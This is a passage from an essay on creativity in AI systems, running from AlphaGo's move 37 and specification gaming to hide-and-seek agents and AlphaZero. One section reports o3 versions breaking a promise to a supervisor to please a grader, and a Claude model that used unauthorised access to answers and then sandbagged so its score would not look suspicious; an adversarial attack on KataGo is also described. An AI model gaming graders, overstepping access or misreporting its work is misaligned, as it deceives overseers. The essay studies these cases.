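Bailey argues that AlphaGo might not have played the move if DeepMind had trained it again, because chance affects the choice of training positions, the opponents in self-play and the simulations during the game. A second AlphaGo might never have learned that such moves are valuable. KataGo, which other people trained separately, is the nearest thing to a rerun. It also favours the move, so luck is a poor explanation for AlphaGo's high estimate of the move's value. But Bailey is probably right that the choice was not inevitable. Several moves were about equally good, so a small accident could have led AlphaGo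 to play a different one.

### Simulation without general understanding

Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like mental simulation, one of the two abilities that psychologists associate with insight in animals, but lacks the other, reasoning about general properties.

AlphaGo's search tries a move in a model of the game, follows the consequences and can drop the move without playing it. An exploration bonus makes the search also consider moves that AlphaGo's training doesn't favour. Halina compares this search with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Popperian creatures", which test hypotheses internally before acting on them.

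The comparison is fair, but Deep Blue also tried moves in a model before playing them. It evaluated thousands of times more positions against Kasparov than AlphaGo did against Fan Hui, according to Silver and colleagues. Simulation alone therefore cannot distinguish insight from mechanical search. Halina emphasises that AlphaGo's networks guide its search towards promising moves, and this guidance distinguishes AlphaGo from the thief who tries every code on a safe.

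Halina illustrates the missing ability with variants of the game. In Tibetan Go, a player who holds all four corner points gets a bonus. People can usually adapt to such a rule, but AlphaGo cannot, because its input describes only a 19 × 19 board under standard Chinese rules with a komi (the points White receives for moving second) of 7.5. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, calls move 37 creative but acknowledges the general limitation in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), where he says that a person does not need another 2,000 years to work out how to play if someone changes the rules.

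These examples are a slightly unfair test of AlphaGo, because it has no input for a new rule. KataGo can take a different komi, and Morse practises against it with 35 points in his favour. The fixed komi was thus a choice by AlphaGo's designers rather than a limit of the method. But a corner bonus would probably require new training, and AlphaGo cannot apply what it learned about Go to anything else. Halina is right that it lacks this ability, though the variants alone do not prove it.

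### Did AlphaGo change Go or itself?

Halina nonetheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, Boden's term for changing a conceptual space, which is a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. Halina argues that AlphaGo transformed the one Go players shared. For example, it often left a joseki, a standard sequence that players considered fair to both sides, unfinished to play elsewhere. It also crawled along the second line, known in a proverb as "the route to defeat".

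Human play changed after the match. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. Move quality improved comparatively little over the first 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. The researchers also recorded the move at which each game first departed from all earlier games in their data. This move had tended to come later as the stock of known openings grew, but it came sharply earlier after the programs arrived.

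New moves improved more than familiar ones. Before the programs, new moves scored on average 0.61 lower than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only 0.09 lower (0.61 − 0.52).

Several results suggest that players did not improve only by memorising the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between moves 21 and 50, when players are nearly always in new positions, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

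These results are hard to interpret because players practise with programs like KataGo, and KataGo also grades their moves. Players may have picked up its preferences, which would raise their scores even where those preferences are wrong. Comparing the years before and after AlphaGo also cannot separate the influence of its games from that of the programs that players could soon use at home. Wu suspects that rapid, consistent feedback has helped people more than any big strategic idea. Morse, however, describes a new idea that players learned from the programs, which is that they can break off any standard sequence early if the rest of the board warrants it. Halina noticed the same habit in AlphaGo.

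The programs' influence on human players doesn't show that the programs were creative, since a new pigment can change how people paint without being creative. AlphaGo has a better claim to creativity than the pigment or TD-Gammon. TD-Gammon broke with expert custom but had never followed it, whereas AlphaGo's policy network had learned human custom and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the shoulder hit. AlphaGo's search then selected the move despite that estimate.

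But playing move 37 did not change the policy network, which would have given the move the same tiny prior in the same position the next day. AlphaGo came closest to changing its own way of playing during training, when self-play turned a copy of the imitation network into a stronger player and the value network learned from that copy's games. Even then, the reward, the rules and the search method stayed as DeepMind had set them. For AlphaGo, move 37 was exploration, because the move had always been among its options, though ranked very low. The transformation happened among Go players. Halina's use of Boden's term describes the move's influence on them well, but it gives no reason to expect a program to transform its own way of thinking.

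### A trap that a beginner could see

If good judgement of positions produced move 37, the limits of that judgement matter. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial policies in Go*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program plays ordinary Go badly. In one game they analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9. The attacker then gave up a small group of stones and let KataGo enclose it in a ring of stones. The attacker surrounded that ring from outside over more than a hundred moves.

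Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost. In another game, its estimate of its chance of winning went from 91% to under 1% and then to above 99% within six moves. In several positions, KataGo missed the right move even after a search of a billion simulations. Wu has suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal play.

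The attack targeted KataGo, so it does not show that AlphaGo had the same weakness. It does show that a program can judge ordinary positions better than any person and still fail to apply an elementary idea, that surrounded stones are in danger, to an unusual shape. Similarly, the *Breakout* agents could clear a whole wall but could not finish a tunnel in the wrong place. The attacking program also found an unexpected solution. Its strategy earns a high reward but is terrible by the standards of Go, and people who call move 37 creative because it was surprising and effective will have to decide whether this strategy is creative too.

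According to Morse in his interview with Lantz, the known trick no longer works because KataGo's developers trained it on the positions it had been getting wrong. He believes KataGo has many other weaknesses, though most are probably harder for people to understand, and he says that Shin Jinseo did not use any such trick to win. Morse finds these attacks boring because more training can remove each one. But the need for that training is relevant to judging KataGo's flexibility. A person who had lost a large group this way would probably look out for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo needed training on such positions before it stopped making the same mistake.

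## The boat that never finished its race

In 2016, OpenAI trained a boat-racing agent that earned an excellent score without finishing the race. Like the program that beat KataGo, it did very well by its reward but badly by ordinary standards.

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race round a course, and most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game does not directly reward progress along the course, and players score by hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, using the score as the reward.

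The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored more than a player can by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

The agent's 20% higher score is weak evidence that it played better than people. OpenAI does not say what the human players were trying to do, and anyone trying to win the race would have had little reason to stop in a lagoon. OpenAI also reports no test in which the targets moved or reappeared at a different rate, so the agent could have been responding to the targets or repeating a fixed circle that happened to be well-timed.

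### When circling pays

A small example with invented numbers shows why training can favour the lagoon. Suppose a racing boat hits a target every 5 seconds and the race ends after 100 seconds. A circling boat hits one only every 7 seconds, but it can carry on indefinitely. Each target is worth 1 point. With a discount of 0.99 per second, the two plans are worth:

- racing: 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 12.3
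- circling: 0.99⁷ + 0.99¹⁴ + 0.99²¹ + … ≈ 13.7

Circling earns points more slowly, but it is worth more because a boat that finishes the race stops earning points. A prize for finishing could reverse this. It would arrive after 100 seconds and count for only 37% of its face value, so it would have to be about 4 points to make finishing worth as much as circling.

A different discount could also reverse the result. At 0.95 per second, racing is worth 3.4 and circling only 2.3, so training would favour racing, though the agent would understand no more about racing than the one in the lagoon. The designers would see a boat doing what they wanted and might never learn of the flaw in their reward.

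OpenAI suggested several remedies, including training agents to imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. That would probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but it would also make welcome surprises such as move 37 less likely.

### One kind of ingenuity, two verdicts

Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of an objective without achieving what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeepMind had collected about 60 examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent turned the block upside down instead.

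Krakovna and colleagues point out that the flipped block is a good sign to someone testing a learning algorithm, because the agent found a new way to reach the objective it was given. The same ingenuity is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked. The researchers blame the designers' specification of the task, not the algorithm. A better algorithm may even make things worse by finding an intricate exploit that a poorer one would have missed.

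"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" places the flipped block and move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum, according to how well the specification matched the designers' aim, and says there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. It correctly locates the mismatch outside the agent. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win and rewarded it for winning, whereas the Lego researchers rewarded their agent for the height of a block's underside, which they did not care about.

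But the two solutions also differ in the skill they required, which the spectrum leaves out. Turning the block over was easier than stacking it, while move 37 depended on a judgement of the position that leading professionals did not share. Even with a perfect specification, the flip would not have been impressive. The boat's circles fall in between, since they took some timing and OpenAI's researchers had not foreseen them.

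### Surprises from digital evolution

Digital evolution differs from reinforcement learning but produces similar surprises. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions and copies them with random changes. In engineering work, it makes the most copies of the candidates that score highest on a "fitness function". A candidate doesn't need to learn during its own run, because the improvement comes from selection over many generations. The fitness function plays the same role as the reward in RL, and researchers misjudge it in much the same way.

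*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. In one, MIT Lincoln Labs was evaluating GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code. The faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made it return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

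The other anecdote is about a six-legged robot. Its designers wanted it to have many gaits so that it could switch to another if it was damaged. They used simulated evolution to search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait could exist for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

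Lehman and colleagues class the empty list as the result of a badly specified fitness function and the elbow walk as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. Both met the literal terms of the task, and they differ only in whether the designers wanted the result. If the robot had carried a camera on its back, the elbow walk would have been an exploit too. The anecdotes don't show how often evolution does such things, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions.

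They call evolution creative in the sense that people would call its solutions creative if a human had produced them. This criterion is useful because it keeps people from judging the same result by two standards, but it also changes the process that led to the result. A programmer who returned an empty list would know what sorting is for, and would be either joking or cheating. Only the tests guided GenProg. When we imagine a human in its place, we add the understanding of the task that is in dispute.

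Like other product criteria, the test counts too many things as creative. In an example Brainard borrows from Gaut, an oyster makes a new and beautiful pearl without being creative, though a person who somehow built the first pearl would be creative.

Lehman and colleagues accept that evolution lacks foresight and intention. They adopt the standard definition of creativity, originality plus effectiveness, partly to stay out of the philosophical dispute. Boden has since moved closer to their view. Gaut and Kieran (2018) report in *Philosophising About Creativity* that she now proposes to define creativity as generating new, surprising and valuable "forms" instead of "ideas or artefacts", so that the term can apply to biology. Even under this broader definition, someone has to judge whether an empty list is valuable.

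### Does creativity need value?

If value means reward, the boat's circles were very valuable, and so is every successful exploit. But then a designer could make an agent more creative by writing a careless reward. If value means achieving the designers' aim, no exploit has any value, because an exploit is a solution that misses that aim. The agent's creativity would then depend on what the designers wanted, even though that may have had no effect on its training. The same circles would have been a success if OpenAI had been looking for flaws in the game's scoring.

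Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, would drop the value condition. They see no contradiction in a creative torturer, whose creativity only makes matters worse. A defender of the condition might reply that a new instrument of torture can at least be good as an instrument of torture. Hills and Bird answer with a torturer whose new version of the rack fails because it kills too quickly. It is bad even as an instrument of torture, yet he may have been creative in devising it. The logician Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic turned out to contain a contradiction, but they argue that he would have been creative in writing it even if it had never influenced anyone.

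Hills and Bird's best argument is about the creator's psychology. The astronomer William Herschel discovered Uranus and also believed that the Sun was cool and inhabited. If creativity produces only valuable ideas, Herschel must have used creativity to discover Uranus and some other trait to imagine inhabitants of the Sun. Hills and Bird find this unrealistic, since one powerful imagination explains both.

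The argument applies well to RL. The same learning rule can produce a good solution under one reward and an exploit under another, so it would be odd to call the agent creative only in the first case. Correcting the reward makes the results more useful without making the agent more inventive.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They say that people can recognise creativity without assessing value, and give the example of the Britannia Bridge, completed in 1850 with spans made of huge wrought-iron tubes. They argue that one can see the design was creative without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or benefited anyone. But they also mention that the tubes made very long spans strong enough for trains. That is a judgement that the design worked, which is all the standard definition means by "effective".

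The usual argument that creativity requires value is that random nonsense can be original without being creative. Hills and Bird reply that this shows only that originality is not enough, and that the missing ingredient could be imagination. On their account, a creative individual has many new ideas, generates them through imagination and has the motivation to carry them through. The boat agent does not obviously fit this description. OpenAI reports one solution, with no sign that the agent represented the lagoon as a possibility before trying it. AlphaGo comes closer to using imagination in their sense, because it followed moves through a model of the game before playing them.

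Gaut defends the value condition in *The value of creativity* (2018). He holds that a creative product must be valuable of its kind, but the kind itself may be worthless or bad. A creative torture device is good as a torture device, but that does not make it good to have. Creativity is therefore valuable only under some conditions.

Gaut's proposal handles effective villains well but doesn't specify which kind a thing should be judged as. Hills and Bird note that every object belongs to several kinds, and Brainard asks whether a Banksy street work should count as painting, vandalism or social critique. The boat's circling is an excellent way to score in CoastRunners but a hopeless way to race. Usually the relevant kind is the one the creator intended, but OpenAI intended a race, and no one has identified any intentions in the agent. Someone must therefore choose a kind before applying Gaut's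 condition to the boat. Gaut also requires creators to be agents who respond to reasons, which would probably exclude the boat whichever kind was chosen.

Brainard's own solution is that creativity always has epistemic value, because the creator learns something. A serial killer who devises a new way to stalk victims and a detective who creatively anticipates it gain the same understanding, even though their actions differ morally. This preserves the value condition, but the condition then excludes little, since almost anyone who tries something new learns something from it. It also shifts the dispute over the boat to whether the agent learned anything. Training changed the agent's policy in a useful way, but by learning Brainard means gaining knowledge or understanding, and an improved policy may be neither.

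Research on malevolent creativity, the use of new ideas to do deliberate harm, suggests a more practical version of the condition. Cropley and Cropley, whose 2013 book on creativity and crime Hills and Bird cite, require only that something new solve a problem or meet a need, whether a person's or a group's. A burglar's new way past an alarm would qualify, even though it meets only the burglar's need. The philosopher David Novitz denied that immoral acts can be creative. Paisley Livingston, who argues against him, requires originality to be an effective means to some end, but allows that end to be indifferent or bad.

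This version works for criminals because they have goals of their own. Nobody needed the points from the lagoon. OpenAI wanted a boat that raced, and the agent had no use for points, although its training was designed to increase them. The claim that circling was an effective means to a high score is precise and testable, but it doesn't establish that the score was anybody's goal.

### If a person had found the lagoon

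Lehman and colleagues observe that people often call lawyers creative for finding subtle loopholes. Krakovna and colleagues give a different human example of specification gaming, a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers. Nobody calls copying homework creative. The student's loophole is obvious to the whole class, whereas the lawyer's is hard to see and takes a good knowledge of the law to use.

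By this standard, a person who discovered the lagoon would deserve modest credit. The player would have to notice that the targets came back, work out that circling scored more points than racing, and get the timing right. Other players might well call the trick clever. They would also assume that the player understood the point of the game and chose to ignore it, which is much of why the trick is amusing.

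A loophole is a gap between the wording of a rule and its purpose, so recognising one requires some grasp of both. The agent did not recognise one, because its reward was the score, and whether it finished the race affected its training only through the points. The boat departed from a convention it had never followed, just as TD-Gammon never had the habit of slotting. It was also not cheating, because circling in the lagoon was a good way to do the task, given its reward.

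### Models that can describe the loophole

Language models are a harder case because the text they learn from contains a lot about tests, cheating and what developers want. Developers now also train them by reinforcement, and the models sometimes exploit the automated process that scores their answers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. On some coding and honesty tasks, later versions more often did what they believed the grader rewarded instead of what users or developers wanted. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For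 an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The boat could not have responded to such a difference, because it had no beliefs about graders. The late version of o3 did respond, so a fixed habit of breaking promises cannot explain its behaviour. In its written reasoning, it often stated the choice explicitly and sometimes acknowledged that this conflicted with what its developers wanted. A model's written reasoning does not always match what it then does, so the reasoning is imperfect evidence by itself, but here the behaviour changed as well.

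A model can also learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping the difficult tests of its code, without reasoning about how anyone scores it, as the same researchers point out in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). Such a trick is closer to the boat's circling. Models also differ in how far such habits spread. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models trained to exploit their graders also misbehaved in situations unlike their training. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that exploits were harder than expected to instill through reinforcement, possibly because the Qwen 3 models tended not to carry them over from one coding problem to the next.

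A model that can recognise a loophole has met one condition for a lawyer's kind of creativity, but the loophole may still be dull. In an example that Højmark and colleagues selected, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while a stray note described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The exploit took no ingenuity, because the model had both the request and the description of the grader.

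They cite a more elaborate case from Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That takes some account of how other people will see the result, but the tactic is not new, since students who copy their homework have long added a few mistakes.

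## Tool use in a game of hide-and-seek

The lagoon in CoastRunners never changed, so once the agent scored well by circling, training had little left to improve. Against an opponent that also learns, a good strategy works only until the opponent learns to counter it. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek against each other. The agents learned to build shelters, climb ramps and ride on boxes, although they were not directly rewarded for using any of these objects.

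The game took place in a simulated world with randomly placed walls and rooms. *SRL* (2023), a later paper by another team that trained agents in the same world, lists one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could move boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. During a preparation phase, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. The hiders then received +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The only other term in the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

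### Six stages

At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build closed shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to bring a ramp to the shelter and go over the top. Only 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

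Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began moving a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The researchers called this "box surfing". In the final stage, the hiders locked all the boxes before the seekers could use them.

An example with invented numbers shows how one side's success changes what the other side learns. Suppose the search lasts 100 steps. A seeker can walk through an open doorway and see the hiders after 10 steps, or spend 40 steps fetching a ramp and climbing over the wall.

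| | Walk in | Fetch a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway open | −10 + 90 = 80 | −40 + 60 = 20 |
| Doorway blocked | −100 | −40 + 60 = 20 |

While the doorway is open, training favours walking through it, and a seeker that happens to use a ramp does worse. Once the hiders block the doorway, using the ramp is better by 120 points, even though the reward and the ramp have not changed. Researchers use the term "autocurriculum" for such a series of problems, which learners create for each other by improving.

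Competition seems to have mattered more than a general incentive to try new things. OpenAI also trained agents in this world with a curiosity bonus for rarely visited states, but they moved objects about with no apparent direction and built nothing like a shelter. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a different game between attackers and defenders. When the experimenters stopped one side from adapting, the other side's strategies soon stopped developing too.

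The early stages have appeared in more than one training run. *SRL* reports the same progression from running to shelters, ramps and locked ramps, but its list ends before box surfing. A smaller project, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), reports that strategies emerged faster with about one-twentieth of OpenAI's batch size, the amount of experience used for each update. This is surprising because OpenAI's agents failed to reach the fourth stage in the time allowed when the batches were too small. But the smaller project also changed the game to end as soon as a seeker touched a hider, so the two speeds are not comparable.

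### Riding a box

The designers had put ramps, boxes and locks into the world, and according to Quanta Magazine they had predicted chasing, hiding and forts. They had not predicted box surfing, which worked because of how the simulator moved the agents.

A person standing on a crate cannot move it across the floor by walking. The person's feet push the crate backwards as hard as the crate pushes the person forwards, so if the person holds on to the crate, the two forces cancel. In the simulator, an agent moved by applying a force to itself, without an opposite force on anything else, even when it was not touching the ground. An agent of mass m that gripped a box of mass M and applied a force F would therefore accelerate together with the box at F ÷ (m + M), minus any reduction due to friction.

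Other exploits also depended on gaps in the simulated world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version in which the play area had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. Later hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at just the right angle would pass through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. The paper classes these behaviors as exploiting the environment, because the designers had wanted strategies that a person might try.

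The agents had no basis for distinguishing ramp use, which relies on how the simulated world was meant to work, from box surfing, which exploits a bug. The force that moved the box was as regular as the simulated gravity, and nothing in their training indicated which rules the designers would have endorsed. If finding a use for ramps took ingenuity, finding box surfing took at least as much.

The difference between climbing ramps and box surfing matters to anyone who wants to use the solutions elsewhere. A robot that had learned to climb simulated ramps might manage a real one, but a robot that had learned box surfing would not move when it tried the same thing on a real box. Box surfing also depends on a rule of the simulation rather than a law of nature, so the designers could prevent it by allowing agents to push only when they touch the ground.

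Yet a solution that relies on real physics can be just as fragile. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to design a real electronic circuit. They wanted an oscillator that produced a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, and deliberately left out the capacitors an engineer would use for timing. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was a radio receiver picking up signals from nearby computers. Although the laws of electromagnetism hold everywhere, this circuit presumably needed that laboratory to work. It also failed to do what its designers wanted, whereas box surfing did find the hiders. Whether a solution relies on real physics is therefore separate from how widely it works and whether it serves its purpose.

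### Five tests in the same world

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents could use their skills outside hide-and-seek. They trained a hide-and-seek agent further on each of five new tasks and compared it with two others, one that started from random weights and one that had earlier been trained in the same world with the bonus for rarely visited states.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
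|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes slide out of sight to the left or right and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than training with the bonus |
| Lock and return | Find a box among several rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
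| Blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | No better in the end, and slightly slower to learn than from random weights |

The last result is the most telling. The agent had built shelters in millions of games, but when it had to enclose a cylinder, it had no advantage over an agent that had never moved a box. A person who could build one of these shelters would hardly need to learn to build the other.

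Baker and colleagues suspect that hide-and-seek training helped where the agent could reuse its representation of the scene, such as where objects were, and did not help where it needed to reuse a skill. They describe the skills as entangled. Presumably the weights that guided a box into a gap were also involved in avoiding seekers, so further training could not easily keep one skill and discard the other. If so, the agent had the skill but could not access it. That is a fairer reading than saying it had learned nothing, although an inaccessible skill is not much use for a new problem. The *Breakout* agents that could not finish a tunnel in an unfamiliar column had no chance to retrain, so the hide-and-seek agents faced an easier test in that respect.

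OpenAI expected more varied worlds to produce more reusable skills, and a robotics experiment from November 2026 supports this. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) had one language model write a program to control a robot arm, and a second model read the program and set new problems for it. As an adversary, the second model looked for changes to the scene that would make the program fail. This raised success in unfamiliar scenes by roughly 14 to 20 percentage points. As a collaborator, it proposed related tasks that the program could not yet do. Programs developed from a single task succeeded on 62.8% of attempts at the other tasks in the same set, compared with 11.7% without the second model.

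A rival made the program more robust at one job, while a partner that varied the job made it useful for more tasks. Hide-and-seek had only a rival. The comparison is loose, because language models already know much about objects before they start and a program is much easier to extend than a network's weights. Still, it suggests that the poor transfer in 2019 was not an inevitable result of agents setting each other problems.

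### What would count as insight?

Köhler's chimpanzees, which stacked boxes to reach bananas, are the classic case of apparent insight in animals. *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024) traces the usual requirement for insight, a sudden solution without trial and error, to William Thorpe. The psychologist Nathan Emery adds that the animal should adapt earlier behaviour into new actions and not merely repeat a learned response.

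A young elephant called Kandula came close to meeting this standard. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, hung fruit out of his reach and left a large plastic cube in the yard. For six sessions he never used the cube to get food. In the seventh he walked away from the fruit, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the fruit and stood on the cube. When the researchers replaced the cube with a tractor tyre, he used that in three of four sessions. Two adult females were given a tub, but in 28 sessions they never moved it to reach the food.

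The tyre makes this more than a memorised trick. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) sets a similar standard, requiring a robot that has learned a task with one tool to choose a substitute and transfer the skill to it.

The hide-and-seek agents clearly lacked insight by Thorpe's definition. Seekers took 100 million games to learn to use ramps, or about 190 years of continuous play at one minute per game. Their ramp use could pass for insight only to someone who hadn't seen them learn it, as could the way Morgan's dog opened its gate latch.

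Animals also bring past experience to new problems. Kandula had already played with the cube, and his keepers had trained him to stand on a tub. Robert Epstein and colleagues showed in 1984 how much such experience can explain. They taught pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb a fixed box and peck at a toy banana. Then they hung the banana out of reach, with a movable box nearby and no green spot. The pigeons looked back and forth for a while, then abruptly pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with two pigeons that had learned to push the box away from the spot. One pushed it away from the banana, and the other did not push it at all. The sudden solution had depended on exactly what the birds had learned.

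Rodrigues and colleagues built a video-game version of this test in which pigeons learned to use barriers and portals separately. Only three of the eight pigeons reached the new puzzles, but some of those combined the tools. A version for hide-and-seek agents would teach climbing and box-moving in separate games and then present a wall that requires both. Experimenters would learn more from this than from another hundred million games of practice, because they would know that the combination was new to the agent.

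Even an agent that passed Thorpe's test might not understand what it was doing. New Caledonian crows will drop stones to get food without training, but according to *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* they pay no attention to how heavy the stones are. Shupe argues that animal and human insight are probably different abilities, because researchers identify human insight largely by the "aha" feeling that people report. A result on Thorpe's test, pass or fail, therefore does not settle whether an agent has what people mean by insight.

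### Hide-and-seek with prior knowledge

In October 2026, a company called MirroS revisited the game in *AgentGarten*, using agents whose pretrained model had already learned what ramps are for. The agents saw the world through generated video and acted by writing short Python programs. One hider prepared the scene, then one seeker searched it. After each round of five games, both wrote down what they had learned for use in the next round. Hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4 (20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (50 games). In the earlier experiment, these behaviors took 25 million and 100 million games.

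The report on AgentGarten rightly warns against using this comparison to calculate how much more efficient one set of agents is than the other. OpenAI's agents started from random weights but received exact data on objects, while the new agents had general knowledge of tools but had to work out how to apply that knowledge from what they saw. In one game, a seeker whose leap fell short moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. This is good evidence of flexibility, and the adjustment was much quicker than anything in the 2019 results.

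Ramp use by newer agents is weaker evidence of novelty, because the idea of climbing a ramp to get over a wall appears in many texts and pictures, and OpenAI's experiment is widely described online. The 2019 agents had no such source, so imitation cannot explain their use of ramps. They therefore have a stronger claim to have found the idea for themselves, although the newer agents adapt better.

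### Who would the creator be?

As with TD-Gammon, the discovery happened during training, but all the hiders and seekers shared one set of weights, so no single agent had its own history of learning over those millions of games. When Baker and colleagues gave agents separate weights, all six stages still appeared, but training needed more games.

Perhaps the creator was the competing population. David Silver, as summarised by Dharna and colleagues, similarly argues that self-play in Go is creative because it keeps trying strategies, adopts those that work and builds on them, millions of times over. The population also meets Pearson and colleagues' requirement that creativity be repeatable better than any one agent does, because it went from shelters to ramps to surfing, while a seeker from any one stage had only that stage's tricks.

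It is hard to say what was valuable to the population as a whole. With equal teams, whatever the hiders gained the seekers lost, so the total reward was zero at every step of every game. The population scored no better when it was surfing on boxes than when it was running about at random. Each side's strategies were valuable to that side, and the series as a whole was valuable to the people watching. Human rivalries have the same structure. Locksmiths and burglars have driven each other to great ingenuity over the centuries, but people can credit particular locksmiths and burglars, rather than the two trades together, because each individual had a problem and worked on it. The lack of such an individual in hide-and-seek makes it more tempting to credit the population, but does not strengthen the case for doing so.

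When one side stops learning, the other stops progressing, which shows only that competition was necessary. The environment was necessary too, since fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues made the worlds less varied. Separate populations may even develop the same strategies if they face the same problem. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that try to crash each other inside a virtual computer. A program developed against one fixed opponent beat only about 28% of a collection of human-written programs. As the model had to defeat a growing list of earlier winners, its programs became more general, and those from independent runs behaved more and more alike. A game's designer deserves more of the credit for the players' strategies the more the game determines them.

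OpenAI's designers can therefore fairly take credit for the shelters, since they predicted them and supplied the parts, but they deserve little credit for box surfing, which they did not know their simulated world allowed. If anything in the experiment should be called creative for box surfing, it is the whole training process, and only in Boden's exploratory sense, because the rules allowed every move from the start.

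That process could also run out of new strategies. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) points out that competing learners could in theory innovate endlessly, limited only by their capacity to learn and the strategies their environment allows. Baker and colleagues describe the strategies in their own world as "inherently bounded". Once the hiders have locked everything, further progress probably requires new objects or new rules, which the agents cannot make. In the robot experiment by Yoo and colleagues, a language model chooses the new problems, but it builds them with functions the researchers wrote.

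## Chess programs built to be creative

The hide-and-seek agents developed new strategies as a by-product of competition. Researchers working on chess, many of them at DeepMind, have instead tried to reward variety and surprise directly. Training works by increasing a numerical score, so they had to express parts of creativity as formulas.

Much of this work builds on AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of chess, and learned entirely by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* notes that the same design learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

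One network supplies both a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, and a tree search like AlphaGo's uses them to choose a move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a), summed over the legal moves a

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. p(a) is the probability the network gave move a before the search, and π(a) reflects the share of the search's simulations that went to that move. The second part of the formula pulls p towards π. If the network gave a sacrifice a probability of 1% and 60% of the search's simulations then went to it, training raises the probability towards 60%. AlphaGo's search found move 37 but left the network's low probability for it unchanged, whereas AlphaZero's training makes the network more likely to suggest such moves in later games.

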